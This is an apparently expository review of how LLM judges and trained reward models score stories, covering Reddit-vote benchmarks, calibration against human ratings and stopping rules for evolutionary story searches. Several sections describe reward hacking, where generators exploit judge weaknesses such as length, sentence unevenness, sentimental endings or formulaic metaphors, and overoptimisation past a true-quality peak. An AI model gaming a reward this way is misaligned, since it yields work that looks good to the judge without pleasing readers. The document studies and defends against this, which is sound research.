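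In this example, a judge that makes no errors about shared taste agrees with individual readers 68% of the time and would score 90% against a panel of 20. Agreement figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies also report how many people rated each story and how much they agreed.

A judge that has information about a particular reader's taste can exceed 68% agreement with that reader. The limit is then how consistently the reader would make the same choices again.

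The model also assumes that one reader's particular tastes are unrelated to another's, but readers may fall into groups. If half of them love a neat moral and the other half hate it, the average rating may be the same with or without one, and a judge trained on averages will learn to ignore morals even though every reader cares about them.

Agreement among judges does not show that they agree with readers. In the five-sentence study, the reliability of ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.86 to 0.94 for the three LLM judges, 0.43 to 0.71 for ordinary readers, and 0.62 to 0.90 for experts. The LLM judges were the most consistent group, but their ratings of the AI stories were the furthest from the experts' ratings. Adding more LLM judges would have made the average score steadier without bringing it closer to the experts' ratings.

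### Choosing whom to please

A designer can aim for stories that readers enjoy most on average, that experts judge to be good, or that suit one reader's taste. Suppose a generator has written three stories about a woman who returns a library book forty years late.

In "The Fine", the librarian calculates what the woman owes, tears up the bill and gives her a new library card. "The Borrowing Card" consists of short scenes about the people who borrowed the book before her. The last borrower is her brother, and readers have to infer that he died and that she kept the book because it has his signature in it. In "The Spine", the woman spends most of the story repairing the binding before she returns the book.

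Five ordinary readers and two experts rate the stories out of 10. One of the ordinary readers, Ruth, is a bookbinder.

| Story | Four other readers | Ruth | Average of ordinary readers | Two experts | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Fine" | 8, 8, 7, 7 | 6 | 7.2 | 5, 5 | 5.0 |
| "The Borrowing Card" | 9, 4, 5, 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 9, 8 | 8.5 |
| "The Spine" | 4, 5, 6, 4 | 10 | 5.8 | 6, 7 | 6.5 |

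Any of three stories can correctly be ranked first, depending on which readers count. "The Fine" has the highest average enjoyment, the experts rank "The Borrowing Card" first, and "The Spine" is the best choice if the generator is for Ruth.

Averaging all seven ratings still involves a choice about whose taste counts, because the winner depends on how many experts are recruited. "The Borrowing Card" would win with an average of 6.7, just ahead of "The Fine" with 6.6, but "The Fine" would win if either expert were missing. The people recruiting the experts might not notice that they were making this choice.

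Average enjoyment is a sensible goal for stories meant for a wide audience, but it requires many raters and favours stories that few people dislike. It also depends on who rates them. Reddit votes, for example, measure the enjoyment of people who use a particular forum. Repeated selection could make these biases worse by removing stories like "The Spine" in the first round, before the search can develop them.

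Experts may be a better standard for stories meant for a literary magazine. They may notice stock phrases that readers of a single story miss, but their ratings are a poor guide to what most people will enjoy. Two experts can also share a preference that other experts would reject.

A reference story can give an off-the-shelf judge a more specific standard. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a judge that compares each candidate with a reference and reports 75% pairwise accuracy against human assessments. The designer's choice of reference then becomes part of the standard. If all the candidates are far worse than the reference, the judge may mark them all "significantly worse" and be unable to rank them, so a prize-winning story could be a poor reference for the early generations of a search.

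Training a story generator for one reader avoids averaging different tastes, and that reader would get a story they love instead of one they find acceptable. But they would have to rate enough stories for a judge to learn what they like. Their ratings might also change with their mood, or as they tire of reading about the same subject.

A designer can postpone the choice by keeping the three scores separate during the search, as *StorySpark* does. No library story beats another with all three of ordinary readers, experts and Ruth, so all three stories would survive and could produce new ones. The designer would still have to decide which story to show to whom, but could do so after seeing the stories that each set of preferences had produced.

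## Judges trained on readers' choices

Once a designer has decided whose taste should count, they can train the judge on those readers' past choices. An off-the-shelf judge, by contrast, scores stories by whatever standard of quality it picked up in general training. Training a judge on readers' choices takes thousands of examples, so researchers often collect them from websites where people already vote on stories.

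### Two kinds of trained judge

The older kind is the Bradley-Terry reward model, named after two statisticians who published a method for ranking from paired comparisons in 1952. It reads one story at a time and gives it a score, s. The method assumes that readers prefer story A to story B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

To build such a judge, researchers add a layer that outputs a single number to a language model. They then train it on pairs in which readers preferred one story, adjusting the weights to reduce

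loss = −log P(chosen story beats rejected story)

If the judge gives the chosen story 2 and the rejected one 1, the formula predicts a 73% chance that readers prefer the chosen story, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the predicted chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so reducing the loss pushes the chosen story's score up relative to the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Because the stories in a pair usually share a prompt, training does little to make scores comparable between stories from different prompts, such as a ghost story and a comedy.

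The newer kind, the generative reward model, reads two stories and answers in text. It may output only "A" or "B", or first write out its reasons.

### Learning from Reddit votes

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds on stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users reply to prompts with stories and readers vote for the ones they like.

A raw vote count is a poor label, because early stories have longer to collect votes and small differences may be chance. Fein and colleagues kept only stories with at least 10 votes. They paired two stories only if the vote counts differed by at least 25% and the story with more votes was posted later. For example, they could pair a story posted on Monday with 12 votes and one posted on Tuesday with 40, because extra time can't explain the later story's lead.

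The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs. To remove this bias, Fein and colleagues discarded more pairs until longer and shorter stories won about equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

Filtering mattered more than the amount of data. Small judges trained on several hundred thousand pairs or more, but without the full set of filters, did worse on the test. Accuracy levelled off at 65% without the timing rule. It reached 70% when only the length correction was missing, and that judge strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.

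| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, off-the-shelf | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, off-the-shelf | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off-the-shelf | 73% |
| Trained generative model, reasons first | 72% |
| Trained generative model, answer only | 78% |
| Trained Bradley-Terry model | 78% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best off-the-shelf judge in the study, but all these models are now old. The trained judges had only seven or eight billion parameters, so they were cheap to run.

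By the earlier formula, increasing agreement from 73% to 78% raises the correlation from about 0.66 to about 0.77. Picking the top-scoring story of 16 would then raise the human score by 1.36 standard deviations instead of 1.17. The true correlations are probably somewhat lower, because discarding close votes also removed the hardest pairs.

Writing out reasons made the trained judge worse at matching the voters' choices. It had learned to reason from examples written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the voters only 70% of the time, so it may have picked up some of GPT-4.1's preferences too. Larger versions of the reasoning judge did better, agreeing with the voters up to 74% of the time.

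The trained judges learned the preferences of one Reddit forum's users. For *LitBench* (2025), Fein, Russo and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories and found that the winners often had a twist or a surprising joke. In one winning story of about 50 words, a singer bows to thunderous applause and then starts washing her hair. A separate analysis linked winning to witty dialogue and characters' inner thoughts, and losing to long passages of world-building. The first version of the study notes that Reddit users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that people also vote for social reasons.

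### Agreement on new stories

All of these figures come from stories posted on Reddit, whereas a judge in an evolutionary run compares stories written by a model. To test their judge on such stories, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The trained Bradley-Terry judge picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 10 to 13 crowd-workers compared each pair.

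The readers agreed with the trained judge 56.4% of the time. The 2025 version of the study reports a similar 57%, and adds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. With 400 to 520 choices, random variation would typically shift the result by two or three points, so the trained judge probably did better than guessing.

However, choosing between the best and worst of 64 stories should have been easy. On average, the highest and lowest of 64 draws from a bell curve are about 4.7 standard deviations apart. If c is the correlation between the judge's scores and one reader's ratings, that reader prefers the top-scoring story with probability

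P = Φ(4.7c / √(2(1 − c²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For P to be 56%, c has to be only about 0.05.

Disagreement between readers lowers c, but only extreme disagreement could explain this result on its own. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.77 with readers' shared taste, and two readers' ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. Then c would be about 0.42, and readers would choose the judge's favourite 94% of the time. The real figure may be so much lower because 64 stories by the same model are more alike than stories by different Reddit users, or because the judge is worse at assessing machine-written text.

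Another test points to the second explanation. Fein and colleagues tried their best judge on five other sets of writing comparisons, which consist mostly of edited drafts of machine-written text. It was right 67% of the time on one set but only 47% to 54% on the other four, about the same as guessing. But editing a draft changes less than writing a different story, so these comparisons may have been harder.

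### Human stories against machine stories

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, a test that includes both human and machine writing. Each of its 1,133 items contains a premise and four stories, and the judge has to pick the preferred story. Guessing gets 25% right, versus 50% in LitBench, so scores on the two tests can't be compared directly.

The best existing model, GPT-4o, got 66.3% right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 56.8%. Several general-purpose reward models scored below 25%, one of them 14.9%. These scores are clearly worse than guessing, so those models usually rated the wrong story higher. Existing models did much worse when a person had written the preferred story, which Xia and colleagues interpret as a tendency to favour machine-written stories.

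This interpretation depends on how Xia and colleagues chose the correct answers. Language models wrote all four stories in 624 items. Four other models ranked these stories, and students of English checked the ranking or made their own when the models disagreed strongly. The other 509 items contain one human story and three machine-written ones. For these, the researchers assumed that the human story was best and asked annotators to confirm it. They dropped 91 items because the annotators were unsure.

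Annotators who know the expected answer may accept it too easily. The design also rewards recognising human writing. A judge that chose the human story whenever there was one, and guessed on the other items, would score about 59% without assessing quality, which is higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. Ordinary readers have sometimes preferred machine-written stories, so a judge that fails on the items with a human story may still agree with those readers.

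### Whether models prefer their own text

Xia and colleagues suggest that the low scores arise because language models favour text written by language models, and cite earlier research on G-Eval, an evaluator based on GPT-4. This bias is broader than self-preference, in which a model favours its own writing. StoryRMB doesn't separate the two biases. GPT-4o wrote some of the stories in the test and was still the most accurate existing judge, so there is no sign that a preference for its own work seriously reduced its accuracy.

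Earlier experiments give mixed evidence of self-preference. Pan and colleagues' GPT-3.5 judge did not clearly overrate its own essays in a fresh conversation, while Tutone and colleagues' judge gave perfect creativity scores to five different models, which suggests a general bias toward machine writing. To measure self-preference directly, researchers would have several models judge their own and one another's stories without labels, then check whether each model chose its own stories more often than human readers chose them. Without that comparison, a model that writes better stories would look biased for choosing them.

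In an evolutionary run, a judge's bias toward machine writing in general matters less than a bias toward the most typical machine-written stories, which would make each generation more formulaic. Using the same model as generator and judge may increase this risk, because the phrases it writes most often may also be the ones it scores highest.

### A judge trained to recognise better stories

Xia and colleagues also trained a reward model, StoryReward. The version based on the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 75.0% on StoryRMB. A version based on Llama scored 61.4%, lower than GPT-4o.

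Only about 6,000 of the roughly 100,000 training pairs reflect what readers did. Each of these contains two similar stories from Douban, a Chinese website, and the one with more readers is labelled better. In another 30,000 pairs, a language model deliberately damaged a human story, for example by changing only the ending. About 10,000 pairs contain two machine-written continuations of a human story, one by a model that had seen the author's own continuation. In the rest, models wrote both stories, and the label came from another model's choice or from the assumption that a larger model writes better.

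Replacing the Douban pairs with more machine-written ones lowered the score from 75.0% to 73.9%, while replacing the damaged stories lowered it to 69.9%. StoryReward therefore seems to have learned more from flaws researchers deliberately added than from readers' choices.

Its advantage also came mainly from items that included a human-written story. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that it lagged when models had written all four stories, perhaps because good machine-written stories are hard to tell apart. This is a serious limitation for evolution, where the judge has to compare machine-written stories with each other.

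### Whether a closer judge yields better stories

Several studies have compared judges by the stories that result from using them. Xia and colleagues used judges to select finished stories, while *An Analysis of Scoring Methods for Reranking* (Deering and Penn, 2025) used them to choose passages as a story was being written. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) and *EvolvR* each used judges to train a generator with GRPO. People judged the stories in every comparison in the table.

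| Study | Judges compared | Who judged the stories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | StoryReward and other reward models, each picking one of 16 stories | Human annotators | StoryReward's pick was worse in fewer than 30% of comparisons |
| Deering and Penn | A scorer fine-tuned on human ratings and two prompted ones | 64 readers | No significant difference |
| Li and colleagues | A generative judge (68% agreement with experts) and a Bradley-Terry judge (54%) | Human annotators | The generative judge's stories won 62.7% of comparisons |
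| *EvolvR* | A judge that scores stories in pairs (correlation with human ratings 0.62) and one that scores them singly (0.52) | Four expert raters | Average rating of 3.59 out of 5, against 3.54 |

Xia and colleagues' test used about 100 premises. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each, and annotators ranked all 16 before the researchers compared the judges' picks. The test is good evidence that StoryReward can choose well from a small batch by a single generator, despite its difficulty with machine-written stories on StoryRMB. But the generator stayed the same throughout, so it could not learn to exploit StoryReward's weaknesses.

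In a further test, another model judged the selected stories, and StoryReward again did well. That judge had matched the correct answer on 94% of StoryRMB's items with only machine-written stories, but on just 54% of those with a human-written story. The 94% figure is less impressive than it looks because language models had helped decide the correct answers on those items.

Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a better judge can improve training. The 62.7% comes from a comparison in which both generators used the same optimisation method and only the judge differed. But the weaker judge scored 54% on a test of 500 pairs, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. By the usual conversion, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13, compared with 0.54 for the better judge. The result shows that a moderately good judge is more useful than a nearly useless one, but not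 how much a rise from 73% to 78% would achieve.

The full system also beat its starting model in 72.4% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59.1%, and some of the remaining comparisons were ties. The win over Gemini can't be credited to the judge alone, because the generator had also trained on a large collection of story-related text.

A judge that only compares stories doesn't directly give each story the separate reward that GRPO requires. To get these rewards, Li and colleagues chose one story in each group at random as a reference, then gave every other story +1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. If the reference is the best story in the group, all the others get −1, so the rewards don't distinguish between them.

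Li and colleagues' judge wrote out its reasons and was much more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model, the opposite of the LitBench result. The training may explain the difference, since they kept an example of reasoning only if it led to the human label whichever story came first, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct choices. The task may also explain it. Their stories had to follow a given outline and character profiles, and reasoning may help more with checking an outline than with predicting which joke Reddit users will like. The two Bradley-Terry models were also trained on very different data.

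It is unclear how much of that data came from people. The main text of *Rewarding Creativity* describes over 4,000 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters and others on which several language models agreed. But an appendix describes the preference data as machine annotations. Screenwriters did label the 500 test pairs.

### Small gains from better scores

*EvolvR* started with human ratings from HANNA, an existing dataset, and had a language model write arguments to justify them in the voices of several characters, including an academic and a sharp-tongued reader. The researchers then filtered out weak arguments. In one check, they changed the final scores to contradict the argument. If the model didn't detect the contradiction, they discarded the argument as too vague.

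The resulting judge scores two stories on one quality at a time, such as surprise or coherence. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.62, compared with 0.43 for GPT-4o. But training the generator with this judge raised its average human rating only from 3.46 to 3.59, and its coherence rating fell slightly. The trained model's stories beat the original model's 64% of the time but beat the human stories in HANNA only 32% of the time. The raters are described as professional screenwriters in one part of the paper and as members of the research team in another, so they may not have been independent.

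The paper calls the improvement "only moderate" and attributes this to noise in the judge's scores and to distribution shift, meaning that the generator's stories differ from those the judge learned from. Its results on another dataset show how much such a shift can matter. Without further training, the judge's correlation with human ratings was 0.50 on one part and only 0.21 on another.

Training also produced better results when the reward compared each new story with one by the original model rather than one by a human. The paper suggests that the judge can detect small improvements more easily when the two stories are similar in style.

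Deering and Penn fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the HANNA ratings to judge stories and compared it with two off-the-shelf methods: a rating from 1 to 5 and the probability of answering "yes" to a question about quality. The fine-tuned scorer matched human ratings better than a previously tested prompted model on most criteria. But when 64 people each read three stories, one produced with each method, the study found no significant difference between the methods.

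The experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit from fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning raises Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, from 0.2 to 0.3, which corresponds to raising the correlation from about 0.31 to 0.45. Even if each scorer effectively picked the story it scored highest out of ten, the fine-tuned scorer would improve the human score by only about 0.22 standard deviations more. With 64 readers, chance would typically shift the difference between two methods by around 0.15. The finding shows that a better correlation on a dataset may make no visible difference to readers, but not that training a judge is useless.

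### Why a good test score is not enough

A fixed test measures how often a judge is right about a given set of stories, but an optimiser keeps changing the stories in whatever direction raises the judge's score.

A test can fail to reveal that a judge relies on a feature that is easy to exaggerate, such as length, which Gao and colleagues also used as an example. Before Fein and colleagues corrected their test for length, a judge that only counted words would have agreed with Reddit voters on 65% of pairs, more than several of the off-the-shelf models did on the final test. The same judge would score about 50% on the corrected test, but only because the researchers knew to look for length. A judge could still score well by relying on another such feature that goes with good stories in the test.

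The stories StoryReward selected had more uneven sentence lengths than the preferred stories in the test, as measured by kurtosis, which is high when a few sentences are far longer or shorter than the rest. Xia and colleagues suspect that StoryReward treats this unevenness as a sign of quality because human writing in its training data had more of it. This preference might do little harm in a batch of 16 stories, but a generator trained on StoryReward could learn to interrupt long sentences with fragments on every page.

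Xia and colleagues trained an earlier version of StoryReward to prefer original human stories to machine-written ones. Training converged quickly, but the judge scored less than 30% on StoryRMB. They suspect it had learned superficial differences in language. It can't have learned to recognise human writing reliably, since that alone would have scored about 59%.

The same problem can occur while training the judge. *EvolvR* describes an attempt to train a judge by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for scores closer to those given by humans. The reward rose, but the judge had learned to give the most common scores. If most stories get a 3, a judge that always answers 3 is rarely far off, but its scores can't be used to choose between stories.

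Tests can also miss rare errors, such as a judge wildly overrating one story in 10,000. LitBench's test set of 3,543 stories would have a 70% chance of containing no such story. A search that scores 26,000 candidates, as *StorySpark* did, has a 93% chance of finding at least one. This is one way a judge can do well on a test and still be easy to exploit, as in Lyu and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

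*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) illustrates what can go wrong when a generator trains on a preference model's scores. It lists penalties added during creative-writing training. A penalty from step 15 targets garbled text, such as stray foreign characters mid-sentence. One from step 50 targets endings that continue for several sentimental paragraphs after the story is over. By step 85, a penalty targets stories that build a whole world around something like toothpaste or bridge engineering as a metaphor for a single emotional lesson.

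Any reader would notice the garbled text, and a test could easily include it. The toothpaste story is harder to anticipate, and a reader who saw only one story like it might find it original. A collection of Reddit posts would contain few such stories, so a judge's accuracy on those posts is weak evidence of how it would score the toothpaste story.

A more relevant test would increase the selection pressure by having the judge pick the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256 stories, then asking readers to compare each pick with a randomly chosen story. If readers' preference for the pick stops growing while the judge's score keeps rising, the judge has reached its limit for that generator. Fein and colleagues' human study comes close, but it used only batches of 64 and compared the best story with the worst. A judge could pass that test by recognising bad stories, even if it couldn't tell a good story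 from an average one.

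## Correcting the judge with human ratings during a run

The search keeps changing the stories, so a judge that passed a test at the start needs checking again during the run. Human calibration means using readers' ratings to check, correct or limit the judge's scores. A few dozen ratings can show that the judge has started scoring stories too high, but they are much less useful for deciding which of two stories to keep.

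### What calibration can change

The usual way to calibrate a judge is to convert its scores to the human scale. If readers give an average of 3.4 out of 5 to stories that the judge scores at 88, the conversion turns 88 into 3.4. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested 17 calibration methods with four judges on five sets of human-rated texts, including summaries and dialogues. Fourteen of the methods brought the scores significantly closer to the human ones. But the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

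For most of these methods, no other result was possible, because an increasing function keeps the stories in the same order. A search that keeps the top 20 stories of 200 therefore keeps the same 20. The scale does matter if a story's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, as in McIntyre and Lapata's system. With scores of 88 and 80, the higher-scoring story's chance is 10% higher. If the conversion turns these scores into 3.6 and 2.4, the same story still has the higher chance, but now by 50%.

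A conversion can't separate tied stories either. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) examined a judge that picked the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, and 67% of pairs were tied. The judge achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly provided information that the scores didn't contain and raised this share from 21% to 61%.

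Calibration can change which stories survive if it takes account of something besides the judge's score. Suppose that readers' ratings fit this formula:

predicted rating = 0.05 × judge's score − 0.4 × length in thousands of words

A 1,500-word story with a score of 90 has a predicted rating of 3.9, while an 800-word story with a score of 88 has a predicted rating of about 4.1 and now ranks first. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) presents a calibration method that can include length in this way. A second judge's score or a count of stock phrases could be used the same way. But the new formula is also a fitness function, so a long search could exploit it by making every story too short.

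Refitting the conversion to the current stories can also help, provided that it doesn't force higher scores to mean higher ratings. In the QDAIF study, for example, readers gave the texts with the highest judge scores the lowest average rating. A conversion that can decrease as scores rise would rank those texts lower. Isotonic regression, a common calibration method, can't do this because its output can only rise or stay flat. Applied to the four score groups in that study, it gives a rating of 2.7 to texts scoring below 0.9 and 3.5 to the rest, which in effect makes the judge a filter that rejects low-scoring texts and treats all others as equal.

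Ratings used to adjust a judge can't also show how good the adjusted judge is, so it needs to be tested on new ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that was adjusted until it gave exactly the same label as humans 80% of the time on 15 software directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, it did so only 51.9% of the time.

### Estimating a generation's quality from 20 ratings

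A small sample of ratings is better suited to estimating how much readers like a whole generation. The method combines the judge's scores for all the stories with human ratings of a random few:

estimated human mean = judge's mean over all stories + mean of (human rating − judge's score) over the rated stories

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no verdicts, the estimate is correct on average no matter how biased the judge is. The paper also proves that, in large samples, this estimate is more precise than one from an older correction based on how often the judge accepts good answers and rejects bad ones.

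Suppose each generation has 200 stories, and the judge and the readers both rate stories from 1 to 5. Readers rate 20 randomly chosen stories from generation 10 and another 20 from generation 30.

| | Generation 10 | Generation 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean, all 200 stories | 3.60 | 4.20 |
| Judge's mean, 20 rated stories | 3.55 | 4.25 |
| Human mean, 20 rated stories | 3.40 | 3.15 |
| Human minus judge | −0.15 | −1.10 |
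| Estimated human mean, all 200 stories | 3.45 | 3.10 |

The judge's mean has risen by 0.60, while the estimated human mean has fallen by 0.35. The proxy gap is therefore 0.95.

With so few ratings, these estimates are uncertain. If the human-minus-judge differences have a standard deviation s, and readers rate m of N stories, the standard error of each estimate is

standard error = s × √(1/m − 1/N)

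With s = 0.8, the standard error is 0.17 for each generation and 0.24 for the change between them. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 0.8 to a rise of about 0.1. Even a rise of 0.1 is far below the judge's 0.60, so the ratings are enough to show that the judge's scores overstated the improvement, but not that the stories got worse. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 0.35, readers would have to rate about 60 stories per generation.

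An ordinary significance test on the judge's own scores would give a false sense of certainty. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the rise of 0.60 is ten times its standard error. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running such tests on raw judge scores. In simulations, the risk of a false finding was often highest when the judge's agreement with people was "almost perfect". This may be because even a small bias looks significant when the judge has little random error.

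How much the judge adds depends on its correlation with readers. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with the judge's scores, the 20 ratings and the judge together are as precise as about 30 ratings alone. If the correlation is only 0.2, including the judge makes the estimate slightly worse than the 20 ratings by themselves. A refined version avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

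estimated human mean = human mean of rated stories + λ × (judge's mean over all stories − judge's mean over rated stories)

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. Arawjo considers a judge worth including if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. By the earlier formula, these limits correspond to about 72% and 65% pairwise agreement. Arawjo's software does not make the correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

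Some judges fall well short of those limits. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares LLM judges' scores with workers' ratings. The scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the ratings, so even an ideally weighted correction could reduce the uncertainty by only about 4%. Calibration removed nearly all the error in the estimated share of outputs that workers accepted, but so did a constant that didn't depend on the judge. A calibrated average can therefore be accurate even if the judge can't tell good texts from bad ones.

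The estimate also depends on how people collect the ratings. The sample has to be random, because ratings of the winners alone don't show how good the other stories are. The same readers should rate stories from both generations, in mixed order and without knowing which generation each story came from. Otherwise, a stricter group of readers could make quality appear to decline. One person needs about 80 minutes to read twenty 1,000-word stories, so ten such checks during a run would take a little over 13 hours.

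Landesberg and Narayan use a similar check to decide whether an old calibration still works. They calibrate a judge on one system's answers, then test whether the average error is still zero for each new system. The calibration held for three altered versions of the system but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, whose answers it overrated by 0.31. The experiment used GPT-5's ratings in place of human ratings. An unhelpful system is also probably easier to detect than a slow drift in style. Each generation in an evolutionary run is in effect a new system, so a calibration from generation 0 would need repeated testing.

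### When to stop

If readers' ratings rise and then fall, the search should stop near the peak. Gao and colleagues gave the best-known description of such a curve in 2022. They measured how far optimisation had moved a model from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, they found that the true score followed

R(d) = d × (α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

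Here α describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and β how quickly overoptimisation reduces the gain. The peak is at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The table shows the curve for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
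| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is broad. In this example, choosing from 16 answers achieves 90% of the greatest gain, and choosing from 1,000 loses only 5% of it. A designer therefore needs to notice a long decline but doesn't need to find the exact peak, which would take a very large number of ratings.

The proxy score can't provide that warning, because it keeps rising after the "true" score peaks. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because their "true" score came from a reward model, which could rate any number of answers. For stories, finding the peak requires human ratings.

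A limit on d from one method doesn't carry over to another either. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d × (α − β log d), and moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for a similar gain. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early. It kept the model closer to its starting point but didn't improve the true score at any given distance. Seed texts may limit a search in a similar way, by keeping new stories close to human examples.

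*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended these curves, still using a model, GPT-4, as the standard instead of human ratings. It found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a generator directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

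Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the reward model. In their theory, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no further gain and risks a decline. They trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters, and the best achievable score closely followed √log M. If the gain is exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons increase it by only about 40%. A plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. The theory also assumes that all the comparisons come from before optimisation, and the researchers leave human preferences and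 fresh comparisons during a run to future work.

New human comparisons might allow a longer run. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model at intervals would raise the final score, but they didn't test this. In their calculation, retraining doesn't change ordinary shrinkage.

A simple stopping rule for a story search is to save each generation, have readers rate a random sample every few generations, and return to the generation with the highest estimated human mean once that mean stops rising. But the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If ten generations were equally good and each estimate had a standard error of 0.17, the highest would exceed the true mean by about 0.26 on average. Estimating the chosen generation's mean from new ratings would remove this bias.

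### Several judges and the errors they share

Adding more LLM judges costs less than adding human raters. If the judges' errors were unrelated, averaging their scores would cancel much of the error. If their errors have an average correlation ρ, k judges provide only as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one statement follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. On this test and two similar ones, the majority vote ranged from 6.5 percentage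 points less accurate than the best single judge to 0.2 points more accurate.

Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as judges of pairs of answers. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, so averaging their scores would reduce error variance by about 29%, compared with 67% for three independent judges.

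A combination of six leading models and five small open ones gave as much information as 3.8 independent judges, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. This extra independent information didn't always compensate for including weaker judges. On one test, the combination's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, against 93.3% for that of the three leading models, though it was more accurate than theirs on another.

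In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains models to comment on stories, a majority vote of LLM judges correlated better with human ratings than any single judge did. Reward models trained for the task did even better.

Part of the human sample should be chosen at random, even if the rest goes to stories on which the judges disagree. If all the judges overrate ornate prose, they will agree about an ornate story, and a sample chosen only by disagreement will leave it out.

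A held-out judge scores the stories without influencing the search. Liu and colleagues used Gemini this way, and its ratings showed that training on another judge's quality score had made the stories less logical. A held-out judge costs little and can check every generation, so a fall in its scores is a good reason to ask readers for ratings early. A rise is weaker evidence of improvement, because the two judges may share errors. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between models from the same company (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. A less accurate held-out judge could therefore detect errors that a stronger one would share with the judge in the search.

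### Human help inside the search

People can also improve how a search makes new candidates. In *A Toolbox for Improving Evolutionary Prompt Search*, Grießhaber, Kimmich and colleagues (2025) evolved prompts for ten language tasks, such as classifying film reviews and summarising conversations. A language model combined and rewrote the prompts. The researchers read its output and revised its instructions when it made mistakes. For example, when it was supposed to list the differences between two prompts but also listed similarities, they told it to leave the similarities out.

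These revisions took about half an hour. They raised the average result by 0.75% with one evolutionary algorithm and, after two rounds of revision, by 1.67% with another. Using an LLM judge to reject poor rewrites before testing improved results by 0.34% to 0.97%. Having people correct the rejected outputs did not consistently improve results further. The researchers averaged over tasks instead of repeating each run, so chance may explain some of these small differences.

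This experiment measured fitness on 200 examples with known answers, so improving how prompts were rewritten could safely lead to better prompts. With a flawed story judge, the same improvement might help the search find the judge's errors sooner. Someone reading the rewrites could notice that each one adds a metaphor and forbid this, but the judge would still reward metaphors that appeared in other ways.

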